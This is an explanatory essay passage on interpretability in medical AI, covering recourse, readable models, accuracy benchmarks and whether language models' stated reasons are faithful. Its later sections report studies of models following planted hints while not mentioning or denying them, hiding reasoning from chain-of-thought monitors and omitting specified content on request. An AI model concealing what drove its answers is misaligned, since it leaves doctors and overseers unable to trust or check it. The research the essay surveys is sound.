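Bad advice can also damage the predictor. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when many people follow recommendations and the operator then retrains the model on the results. If people change features that don't affect the true outcome, those features stop being informative, the model becomes less accurate, and retraining makes the old advice useless. In tests on credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the model. Pneumonia patients have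 less reason to game a score than loan applicants do, but the ambulance example shows that ordinary care can unintentionally have a similar effect.

### Counterfactual images

For an X-ray, a counterfactual is an altered version of the image, such as a chest X-ray changed until the model no longer reports disease. This could be more informative than a heat map, which shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. If the altered image differed only in the metal marker at its edge, a radiologist would see that the model was relying on the marker rather than signs of disease.

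Searching for the smallest change works badly on images. Wachter and colleagues warned that it tends to find images slightly outside the range of real ones, with changes that can be too small for a person to notice. Other methods cover part of the image with preset values, which *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) criticises as implausible. It proposes using a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that the images come to look real.

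Realistic images can mislead because the network that generates them has learned what healthy and diseased chests normally look like, so it may alter details that usually go with a disease but that the classifier ignores. A radiologist could then credit the classifier with medical knowledge it doesn't have. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier, without a separate generator, to work out what would turn a "healthy" image into a "diseased" one. The method is meant to help clinicians understand how a model fails, but the researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for this. Even a perfect image of this kind would show only what the classifier counts as healthy, so a doctor could not use it to predict how the patient's lungs will look after treatment.

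## Can a model be built so that each prediction comes with its reason?

LIME, anchors and LORE use a second procedure to describe a finished model, and the description can differ from what the model did. Designers can avoid this mismatch by making the model itself interpretable. For a table of named features, the model can be a sum of small terms. For images, designers build neural networks whose last steps either compare parts of the picture with known examples or use concepts that doctors already use.

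### Additive models

A generalised additive model applies a separate function to each feature and adds up the results. With interactions between pairs of features, its form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the risk of death, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ can be any curve, so risk might rise slowly until age 70 and steeply afterwards. Each fⱼₖ depends on two features together. The link function g converts the risk to a scale on which the terms add up.

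The toy pneumonia model, f = 5 + 10A + 15B + 20AB − 4S, already has this form, with a g that leaves the risk unchanged. For the older patient with low blood pressure and asthma, it gives

5 + 10 + 15 + 20 − 4 = 46

Removal and SHAP credited the 20 interaction points to age and blood pressure in different ways. The additive model's formula lists those points as one contribution from the two features together, so a reader doesn't have to divide them.

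The list still depends on a convention. The formula

f = 20A + 25B − 4S + 20(A − ½)(B − ½)

gives the same risk for all eight kinds of patient, but age now contributes 20 points instead of 10, and the interaction contributes 5 instead of 20. Both versions are correct, so a hospital that displays contributions has to choose one convention and keep to it. Asthma contributes −4 either way.

When the outcome is yes or no, g usually converts the risk to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The contributions then add up exactly in log-odds, but not in percentage points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a points table for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. An extra point raises the risk from 50 to 73.1 per cent for someone who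 has one point, but only from 88.1 to 95.3 per cent for someone who has three. A doctor who reads "+1 for blood pressure" on such a scale therefore needs the rest of the score to know how much that point changes the risk.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used program for fitting these models. It cycles through the features repeatedly, training small decision trees on one feature at a time to correct the errors left by earlier trees. The trees for each feature add up to a curve that researchers can plot. Caruana and colleagues found the other oddities in the pneumonia records by reading curves like these.

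According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a black box to find the missing terms. The researchers train the black box on the same data, use a post hoc method to see which groups of two or three features it combines most often, and add those groups to an EBM. If the post hoc method picks the wrong group, the EBM may be less accurate, but its contributions still describe how it calculates its predictions.

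### Scoring systems

A scoring system is an additive model with few terms and whole-number points, which a doctor can add up without a computer. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes one for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A total above 1 means the patient may need a diagnostic test.

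| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| aged 60 or over | 4 |
| high blood pressure | 4 |
| body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| body mass index of 40 or more | 2 |
| female | −6 |

A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she screens positive. Without high blood pressure, she would score 0 and screen negative. The table therefore gives an attribution and a counterfactual without extra software.

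Doctors have long built such scores by hand, sometimes by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Rounding can ruin a model. If two features have weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and dozens of others have weights of 0.3 or less, all the small weights become zero, although together they may matter a great deal. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin describes, instead searches directly for the whole-number points b that minimise

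(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

where each bⱼ is a whole number from −10 to 10, and yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the outcome and −1 otherwise. The first part measures how badly the score fits the n patients in the data. The number λ is the improvement in fit that a feature must bring to earn a place in the table. The search is hard, and in 2021 it could take an hour for thousands of patients and tens of features. Intensive care units use a score made in this way to decide on treatment for critically ill patients.

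### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin and her colleagues favour networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of old ones. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, z. It also stores prototypes, q, which are lists of numbers for patches typical of each class. The score for class c is

score(c) = Σₖ wₖ⁽ᶜ⁾ × maxₚ s(zₚ, qₖ)

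The function s gives the similarity between a patch and a prototype. For each prototype, the network takes the highest similarity to any patch in the image and multiplies it by a weight w, then adds up the results. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same class, so it can show people the patch that each prototype represents.

The network, trained on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble those of sparrows in the photographs. Rudin and colleagues compare this with an estate agent who justifies a price by pointing to similar houses that have sold. A heat map is more like an agent who mentions the roof and the backyard without explaining how they affected the price.

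*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) describes a hypothetical survival model that gives a cancer patient an intermediate risk because the patient resembles both someone who died soon and someone who lived longer. The paper recommends using real patients as prototypes so that a doctor can look up their records.

Prototypes can also expose a fault before it affects anyone. A network that relied on the metal markers in chest X-rays might well have a marker among its prototypes, and a radiologist reviewing them would notice. Fixing the fault is harder. Rudin and colleagues discuss a network for mammograms that has learned a prototype of text, such as a patient's ID number. Deleting that prototype can leave one class with fewer prototypes than another and bias the results. They describe replacing it without retraining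 the whole network as an open problem.

The weakness of the design is that it shows exactly which comparisons entered the sum, but not why the network rated two patches as similar. The function s compares lists of numbers that the network itself produced, and two patches with similar numbers may look unrelated to a radiologist. They may also look alike to the radiologist for a different reason. For example, the network may have matched their brightness while the radiologist assumes it matched the shape of a shadow. Rudin and colleagues mention a method for finding out which visual characteristics a prototype responds to, but that is another explanation produced after training.

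### Similar past cases shown afterwards

A hospital program can also show a doctor similar past cases without using them to make the prediction. The program compares the numbers a trained black-box model computes for the new image with those it computed for past images, then displays the closest matches. These matches look much like a prototype explanation, but the model would have made the same prediction if there had been no past images to search.

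*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives k-nearest neighbours as the standard example of a method that truly predicts from past cases. With k = 3, it finds the three most similar patients and returns the majority diagnosis. If two had pneumonia and one was healthy, it predicts pneumonia. If one of the pneumonia cases is deleted and the next closest patient was healthy, the prediction changes to healthy. When a program retrieves past cases only to display them with its prediction, deleting one changes the display but not the prediction.

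Retrieved cases can still be useful as evidence about the patient. If a network predicts cancer and four of the five closest matches were benign, a doctor has a good reason to look again. But the matches don't show why the network predicted cancer. Even if all five were cancers, that would not prove that the network had relied on the features they share. It takes experiments to find out whether showing doctors these matches improves their decisions.

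### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. One part of the network, h, looks at the image x and gives a score to each of several named concepts. A second part, g, predicts the diagnosis from those scores and nothing else:

ŷ = g(h(x))

To train the model, doctors have to label the training images with concepts as well as diagnoses. Engineers have also put a concept-based planner in a real car.

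An invented example shows how a doctor might use the design. A program looks at a photograph of a mole and scores three concepts from 0 to 1: an irregular border (I), several colours (C) and a large diameter (D). It then computes the risk of melanoma, in per cent, as

r = 5 + 40I + 25C + 20D

and recommends a biopsy at 30 or more. For one mole the scores are I = 0.9, C = 0.4 and D = 0, so the risk is 5 + 36 + 10 = 51. The doctor sees that the border is smooth and that a hair lying across it has misled the program. When the doctor changes I to 0, the risk falls to 15 and the program no longer recommends a biopsy. A heat map could have drawn attention to the border, but it would have given the doctor nothing to correct.

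The correction works as intended only if each score reflects just the concept it is named after. When a score also carries other information, researchers call it leakage. Suppose a bluish film over a mole also raises the risk but is not on the list of concepts. If engineers train both steps together, the network may learn to give irregular borders I = 0.6 without the film and I = 1 with it. Both scores correctly mark the border as irregular if the cutoff is 0.5, but the border contributes 24 points without the film and 40 with it. A doctor who is certain that a border is irregular and raises the score from 0.6 to 1 would add 16 points for a film that isn't there.

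Designers can reduce leakage by rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 before the second step. The model then loses its information about the film and becomes less accurate, unless doctors add the film to the list and label it in the training images. Rudin and colleagues describe a related constraint that forces all the information about a concept through one unit of the network. This keeps the concept out of the other units, but that one unit may still carry other information.

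Even without leakage, h remains a black box, so the doctor doesn't learn why the program classified the border as irregular. Rudin and colleagues reply that people can often check the concept by looking at the image, even if they can't follow how the network detected it. Their reply is good for the border of a mole but weaker for a sign that even specialists struggle to see.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

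Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining black boxes. She defines an explanation as a separate model meant to reproduce most of what the black box does. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead and would not need the black box. It must therefore differ somewhere, so "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

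This argument is sound for surrogates that imitate a whole model, but it doesn't cover every statement about a single prediction. "With normal blood pressure, the model would have sent this patient home" is true of the toy model, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once, even though the sentence couldn't replace the model. A proven sufficient reason also has no exceptions. And a program can check whether a surrogate agrees with the black box for the patient in question, as with LORE.

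Rudin has other objections that do apply to such statements. Many of them leave out too much. She shows heat maps for a photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". A doctor may also know something that isn't in the patient's record, and a counterfactual doesn't help them judge how far to adjust the score for it. A points table at least shows them whether the model has already counted it. This is probably the best reason to prefer readable models in medicine, since doctors nearly always know things that aren't in the record.

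Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. A list of three rules that uses age, sex and earlier offences is about as accurate as COMPAS. The example supports models with few inputs more than it supports readable ones, because a black box with three inputs would also have few typing errors.

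The rest of Rudin's case depends on accuracy. If readable models were much less accurate, a hospital might accept imperfect explanations to get better predictions. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She argues that it may often be absent because a limited set of data usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model, though a particular hospital may not find one.

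The same argument implies that two readable models from the set may be equally accurate and still give different reasons for one patient's prediction, or even different predictions. Each reason would be exactly true of its own model, but the patient's explanation would depend on which model the hospital happened to choose.

### The cost in accuracy for tables

Older evidence mostly supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) heterogeneous survivors bias-corrected treatment effects* (Xia, Chang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of models that predict whether patients will return to hospital. No type of model was consistently more accurate,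 although some studies found boosted trees or neural networks more accurate than logistic regression.

Rudin compared readable models with boosted trees, random forests and ordinary neural networks. Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. Given a new table of past cases, they can predict the next case without further training. On *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 carefully chosen datasets, these models did best on small datasets, and boosted trees remained strong.

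Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, ran readable models and black boxes on four benchmark collections, with at most 1,600 training cases for each dataset. TabICLv2 is a foundation model, and CatBoost builds boosted trees. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
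|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees. The EBM is level with CatBoost on two of the collections and behind by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, or 14 to 51 more wrong answers per 1,000 cases. Logistic regression does much worse. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that logistic regression is often difficult to beat after minor data preparation. These results don't support that, though careful work on each dataset might have narrowed the gap.

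The limit of 1,600 cases probably favours TabICLv2, because foundation models work best on small datasets. But newer black boxes already outperform it. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that leads TabICLv2 by 115 points on TabArena's rating scale, so it should beat TabICLv2 on about two datasets in three. Ten other entries rank above that model. The ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, so they don't show how many patients would benefit.

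The evidence on how accurately EBMs predict quantities, rather than classes, is mixed. On 119 datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues found a typical error of 0.60 standard deviations for the EBM, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2. But on small datasets from another collection, Jia and colleagues found that an EBM with four added interactions ranked ahead of XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, and behind only a foundation model. Accuracy also varies among readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas were the best at predicting quantities, but the ranking for yes-or-no outcomes was not stable, so a hospital would have to try several methods.

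Rudin would object that benchmarks hold the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The large gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting those errors. This is a real advantage of readable models that no benchmark measures, and the asthma case is another example. But a team could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result.

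Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The results on tabular data favour the weaker rule, because the accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models varies so much between datasets that a hospital can only measure it by testing both on its own records.

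### The cost in accuracy for images

There is less evidence for images. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were derived from, although they were harder to train. The main test used photographs of birds, and birdwatchers already identify species by separate parts such as the head and the wing bars. Medical scans may be harder to divide into parts, for example when a disease spreads faintly through both lungs. Rudin's own group has also adapted the design to mammograms, and Rudin and colleagues conclude that interpretable networks need not lose accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks.

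The bird results are not enough to support that conclusion. Bektaş and Gönen, who agree with Rudin that medicine should use interpretable models, still wrote in 2025 that combining readability with accuracy is a challenge on medical images and genetic data. Showing that a prototype model is as accurate as the network it was built from also proves little if a hospital could buy a much better one.

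### When a readable model is too large to read

An additive model stays readable only while it is small. The pneumonia records had 46 features, which form 1,035 pairs, and nobody could study that many interaction plots. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that even fairly simple models become hard to interpret when there are more than two possible diagnoses.

Explaining a single prediction is easier, because each term contributes just one number for a given patient. A program can sort the numbers and show the largest. But a short list may leave out the contribution that would have alarmed the doctor, as LIME with K = 2 left out asthma. Anyone who wants to check can still see the whole list, and every number on it is correct.

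Designers can also keep the model small from the start. A small model can be as accurate as a larger one if a program searches for it thoroughly. On one artificial test problem, a standard method produced a decision tree with 16 end points that was right on 69.4 per cent of new cases. A program that searched for the best balance of size and accuracy found a tree with nine end points that was right on 73.2 per cent. The search takes longer, and Billa and colleagues found that methods that require small models generally need much more training time.

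### Readable last steps on pretrained models

Readable models find it hardest to compete with large pretrained networks, which learn from enormous collections of images or text before anyone adapts them to medicine. A designer can try to benefit from that training by keeping the network and making only its last step readable.

Eisenberg and colleagues did this for tabular data with a method called TICL³. For each new patient, it uses TabICLv2 to find up to 400 similar past cases. It then adjusts a linear formula, fitted to the whole dataset, to suit those cases and uses the adjusted formula to make the prediction. LIME also fits a local formula, but only to approximate a prediction that the black box has already made. TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2 and beat the EBM on all four collections.

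The method's feature contributions add up exactly to the score for each class, but they don't explain how the pretrained model chose the similar cases. A feature with a contribution of zero may still have changed the answer by changing which cases were selected. A faster version has a worse problem. In 43.8 per cent of the real cases tested, it gave every feature a contribution of zero, which was true of the formula but useless as an explanation.

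Eisenberg and colleagues knew which features had determined each answer in four artificial tasks, so they could check whether the explanations named the right ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TICL³ averaged 0.54 and the EBM 0.46, while LIME applied to TabICLv2 averaged 0.71. They do not treat this as a direct comparison, since LIME's scores are not used to make predictions. The result does suggest that an exact explanation of a weaker model can be a worse guide to the data than an approximate explanation of a stronger one. A doctor checking whether to trust a particular score needs the exact explanation, but a researcher looking for risk factors may do better with the approximate explanation of the stronger model.

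For images, the same approach would put prototypes or named concepts on top of a pretrained network. The doctor could again follow the last step, but not how the network arrived at the inputs to that step. Free text is even harder to explain. When a model chooses between "admit" and "send home", a designer can make each of the two scores a short sum. But a language model writing a page of advice about a patient chooses each word in turn, and no short sum of concepts or past cases could account for the whole page.

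## When a language model states its reasons, are those the reasons it acted on?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far, including its own earlier output. A doctor can type in a patient's history, ask for a diagnosis, and ask for the reasons in the next message. The same system that gives the diagnosis can now also write a justification in fluent English, with almost no extra effort.

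Like the 1970s program MYCIN, a language model can give reasons for a diagnosis. MYCIN listed the rules it had actually used, but a language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by computing a likely continuation of the conversation. Nothing in that procedure ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the diagnosis. Driving models that describe their own reasoning have the same problem.

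### After the answer, before it, or from another model

A model writes its rationale after its answer, so the rationale can't have influenced the answer. At best, it is an accurate report of the computation that produced the answer, and the model could write such a report only if it had access to that computation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which a model gave a false account of how it reached an answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. In fact, the network had run two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised table to find that a number ending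 in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a different process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains. The model reads these steps when it computes the answer, so they can help it reach that answer, as rough notes help a person multiply large numbers. At best, the chain contains every intermediate result that the answer depended on. But a model making a diagnosis still has the patient's history in its input, so it can also reach the diagnosis directly from the history, whatever the chain contains.

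Designers can also ask a second model to explain a first model's output. Suppose a hospital sends a language model the toy pneumonia model's score of 46, along with the patient's record, and asks for a paragraph explaining the score to the doctor. The language model doesn't have the formula, so it can only guess from general medical knowledge. Medical writing mostly treats asthma as a danger to someone with pneumonia, so the paragraph might well list asthma among the reasons for the high score, even though asthma lowered the score by 4 points. If the hospital also sends the Shapley values of 20, 25 and −4, the paragraph can be as faithful as those numbers, provided the language model copies them correctly.

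### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't compare a model's stated reason with the true one, because they don't know the true one. They can get around this by introducing a cause themselves. They ask the model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasons mention it.

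In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues to prompts that could bias a model's answer. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the first option was correct in every worked example. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The chains of thought gave other reasons for the wrong answers and, according to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), did not mention the cue.

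Anthropic's researchers repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), counting only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which reasoning models followed a hint but wrote that they saw none in the question.

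Reasoning models still seem to be more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models did substantially better than models without reasoning training. However, the comparison used only general-knowledge questions and one kind of hint, in which the user favours an answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so a model might fail these tests and still be reliable in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in unaltered models on ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions whose answers should differ, and supports it with different arguments. A medical version would ask whether patient A is at greater risk than patient B, and then whether B is at greater risk than A. If the model answers yes both times, citing A's age first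 and B's blood pressure second, those reasons can't have decided the answers. Reasoning models were generally more faithful here too, but not entirely.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right in some cases, since every explanation leaves something out. Suppose a referral letter suggests a blood clot in the lung, and a model that would otherwise have missed the clot checks the symptoms against that diagnosis and finds that they fit. If it then cites only the symptoms, its reasoning is genuine but leaves out the letter's role. That omission may still matter more to the doctor than anything in the text. If the model took its diagnosis from the letter and then justified it from the symptoms, the doctor may mistake a repeat of the letter's diagnosis for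 a second opinion.

### Editing the reasoning

The other kind of test changes the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced several versions in 2023. According to *Lie to Me*, they cut the chain short, inserted mistakes, and paraphrased it. If removing the second half of a chain doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using the chain. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters, which it shouldn't if the model relies on the meaning.

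For example, a language model might read the toy patient's record and write "The patient is over 65 and has low blood pressure, so the risk is high. Admit." A researcher changes "low" to "normal" and lets the model continue from there. If it now recommends sending the patient home, its advice depended on that sentence. If it still recommends admission, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have used the record to correct the error, as a doctor would want. Because of that second possibility, an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that the original sentence misstated the model's reasons.

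The simplest test compares the model's answers with and without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues argued that if the answer is the same either way, the reasoning is post hoc and there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, faithfulness by this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. A hospital that took this measure at face value might prefer a weaker model because its explanations seemed more faithful.

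*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that conclusion, which came from a single family of models. The measure is hard to separate from ability. A strong model gets an easy question right with or without written steps, so its answer doesn't change and the measure counts its reasoning as unfaithful. But the test only shows whether the model needed to write the steps down, so they may still describe correctly how it solves such questions.

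### Tests on medical questions

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate medical reasoning. The review names *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) as the study closest to filling this gap. That study tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

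In the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was right, the models chose the hinted answer almost every time. When it was wrong, they produced these results:

| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint, per cent | Fall in accuracy, points | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74 | 65 | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80 | 69 | in 51 per cent of cases |
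| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | almost never |

The models had got about nine questions in ten right without the hint, so in most cases one false sentence led them to miss questions they had shown they could answer. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but still followed it slightly more often than ChatGPT did. The researchers used a program to search for certain phrases that mention the hint, so they may have missed subtle mentions. They also concede that it is unsurprising for a model trained to follow instructions to accept an explicit hint. A doctor's note in a real record would be less blunt, and these figures don't show how often a model would silently copy it.

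In another test, the researchers showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, much as Turpin and colleagues had done. This had almost no effect. When B was wrong, the models chose it in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Newer models may no longer follow such patterns, or these exam questions may have been too easy to reveal the weakness.

In a third test, Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out the quoted passages one at a time and repeated the question. Only about 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer, so the researchers conclude that the stated steps often didn't drive the prediction.

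This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers removed evidence from the question and let the model reason afresh; they did not remove reasoning steps, as *A rubric landscape* says. An exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so the answer may not change when one is deleted, just as the alarm stays on when one of two abnormal blood tests is removed. The model may still have used all of the clues, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that single deletions give only a lower bound on their influence.

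They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which would be odd if the model had needed the evidence. For ChatGPT the difference was 28 percentage points, but the correction rate was based on only about eight wrong answers out of 100. For the other two models, the difference was small enough to be chance. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three. The hint test is much better evidence of unfaithfulness because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

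Afolabi and colleagues also describe an earlier medical benchmark, MedOmni-45°, that used seven kinds of hint. It scored models on accuracy, whether they acknowledged the hints and whether they resisted misleading ones. No model balanced safety and performance well.

### Answers without written reasoning

A chain of thought is most likely to be informative when the model can't solve the problem without it, because a calculation too long for the network to complete internally has to appear partly in the text. This protection is getting weaker. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's newest model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

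In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identified some of the causes that make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, and some changes to a network's architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. Later training can make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

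The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached answers without writing any steps on mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes to solve. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

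OpenAI and AISI study written reasoning mainly to catch AI systems that are about to do something harmful, and their results don't measure how models diagnose patients. But many diagnoses take a doctor less than 40 minutes of thought. If a model can reach such a diagnosis without writing anything, a list of steps before the answer is weak evidence that it needed those steps. A model's ability to omit content on request is also a concern in a hospital. An administrator could instruct a model to consider the cost of a test but not to mention it, and the doctor would see only the medical reasons.

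### Tracing the computation for one prompt

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to find out what it computed instead of relying on what it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps between one prompt and one output token.

A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret, because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million units in place of many of its neurons. Only a few of these units are active at any moment, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers call them features, but "internal features" is a clearer name because it distinguishes them from the features in a patient's record. A researcher labels an internal feature by reading the passages that activate it most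 strongly. If they are all about Texas, the label is "Texas".

The replacement model is a surrogate, so it doesn't match the original exactly. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. The resulting model describes the computation for that prompt only.

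With attention held fixed, the influences on an internal feature t simply add up. As *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, sets it out, the input to t is, apart from a constant,

hₜ = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of an earlier internal feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection from s to t. Each product is an arrow in the graph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internal feature for a disease receives 4 × 0.75 = 3 from "pregnancy", 2 × 1 = 2 from "high blood pressure" and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from "liver problem". Its input is 5.5, and pregnancy contributed the most. The program works backwards in this way from the output token to the words of the prompt. It then deletes the arrows that made little difference, and a researcher groups internal features with similar meanings by hand.

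In the medical example, the prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy involving high blood pressure.

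The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but internal features for it were active before the model answered. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated the pre-eclampsia features. Pregnancy had by far the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features in turn activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two in the model's most likely answers. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, an alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time.

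The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed the original model's internal features for pre-eclampsia while it processed the same prompt. The features for the disease's other signs switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model's question depended on an unstated diagnosis. The changed answer is stronger evidence than the changes inside the network, because the researchers' method of intervening guarantees some of the internal effects.

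After answering, the model also wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. This rationale matched the graph on the main point, though it didn't mention the gallbladder. An explanation written after the answer can therefore be right about the computation.

In another case, the researchers could neither confirm nor refute the model's rationale. The prompt described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. Its rationale was that the symptoms suggested heart failure and that chest pain could point to a more urgent heart problem. The graph contained internal features for such a problem, but the listed symptoms barely influenced them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses, or whether the danger of the second had affected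 its choice.

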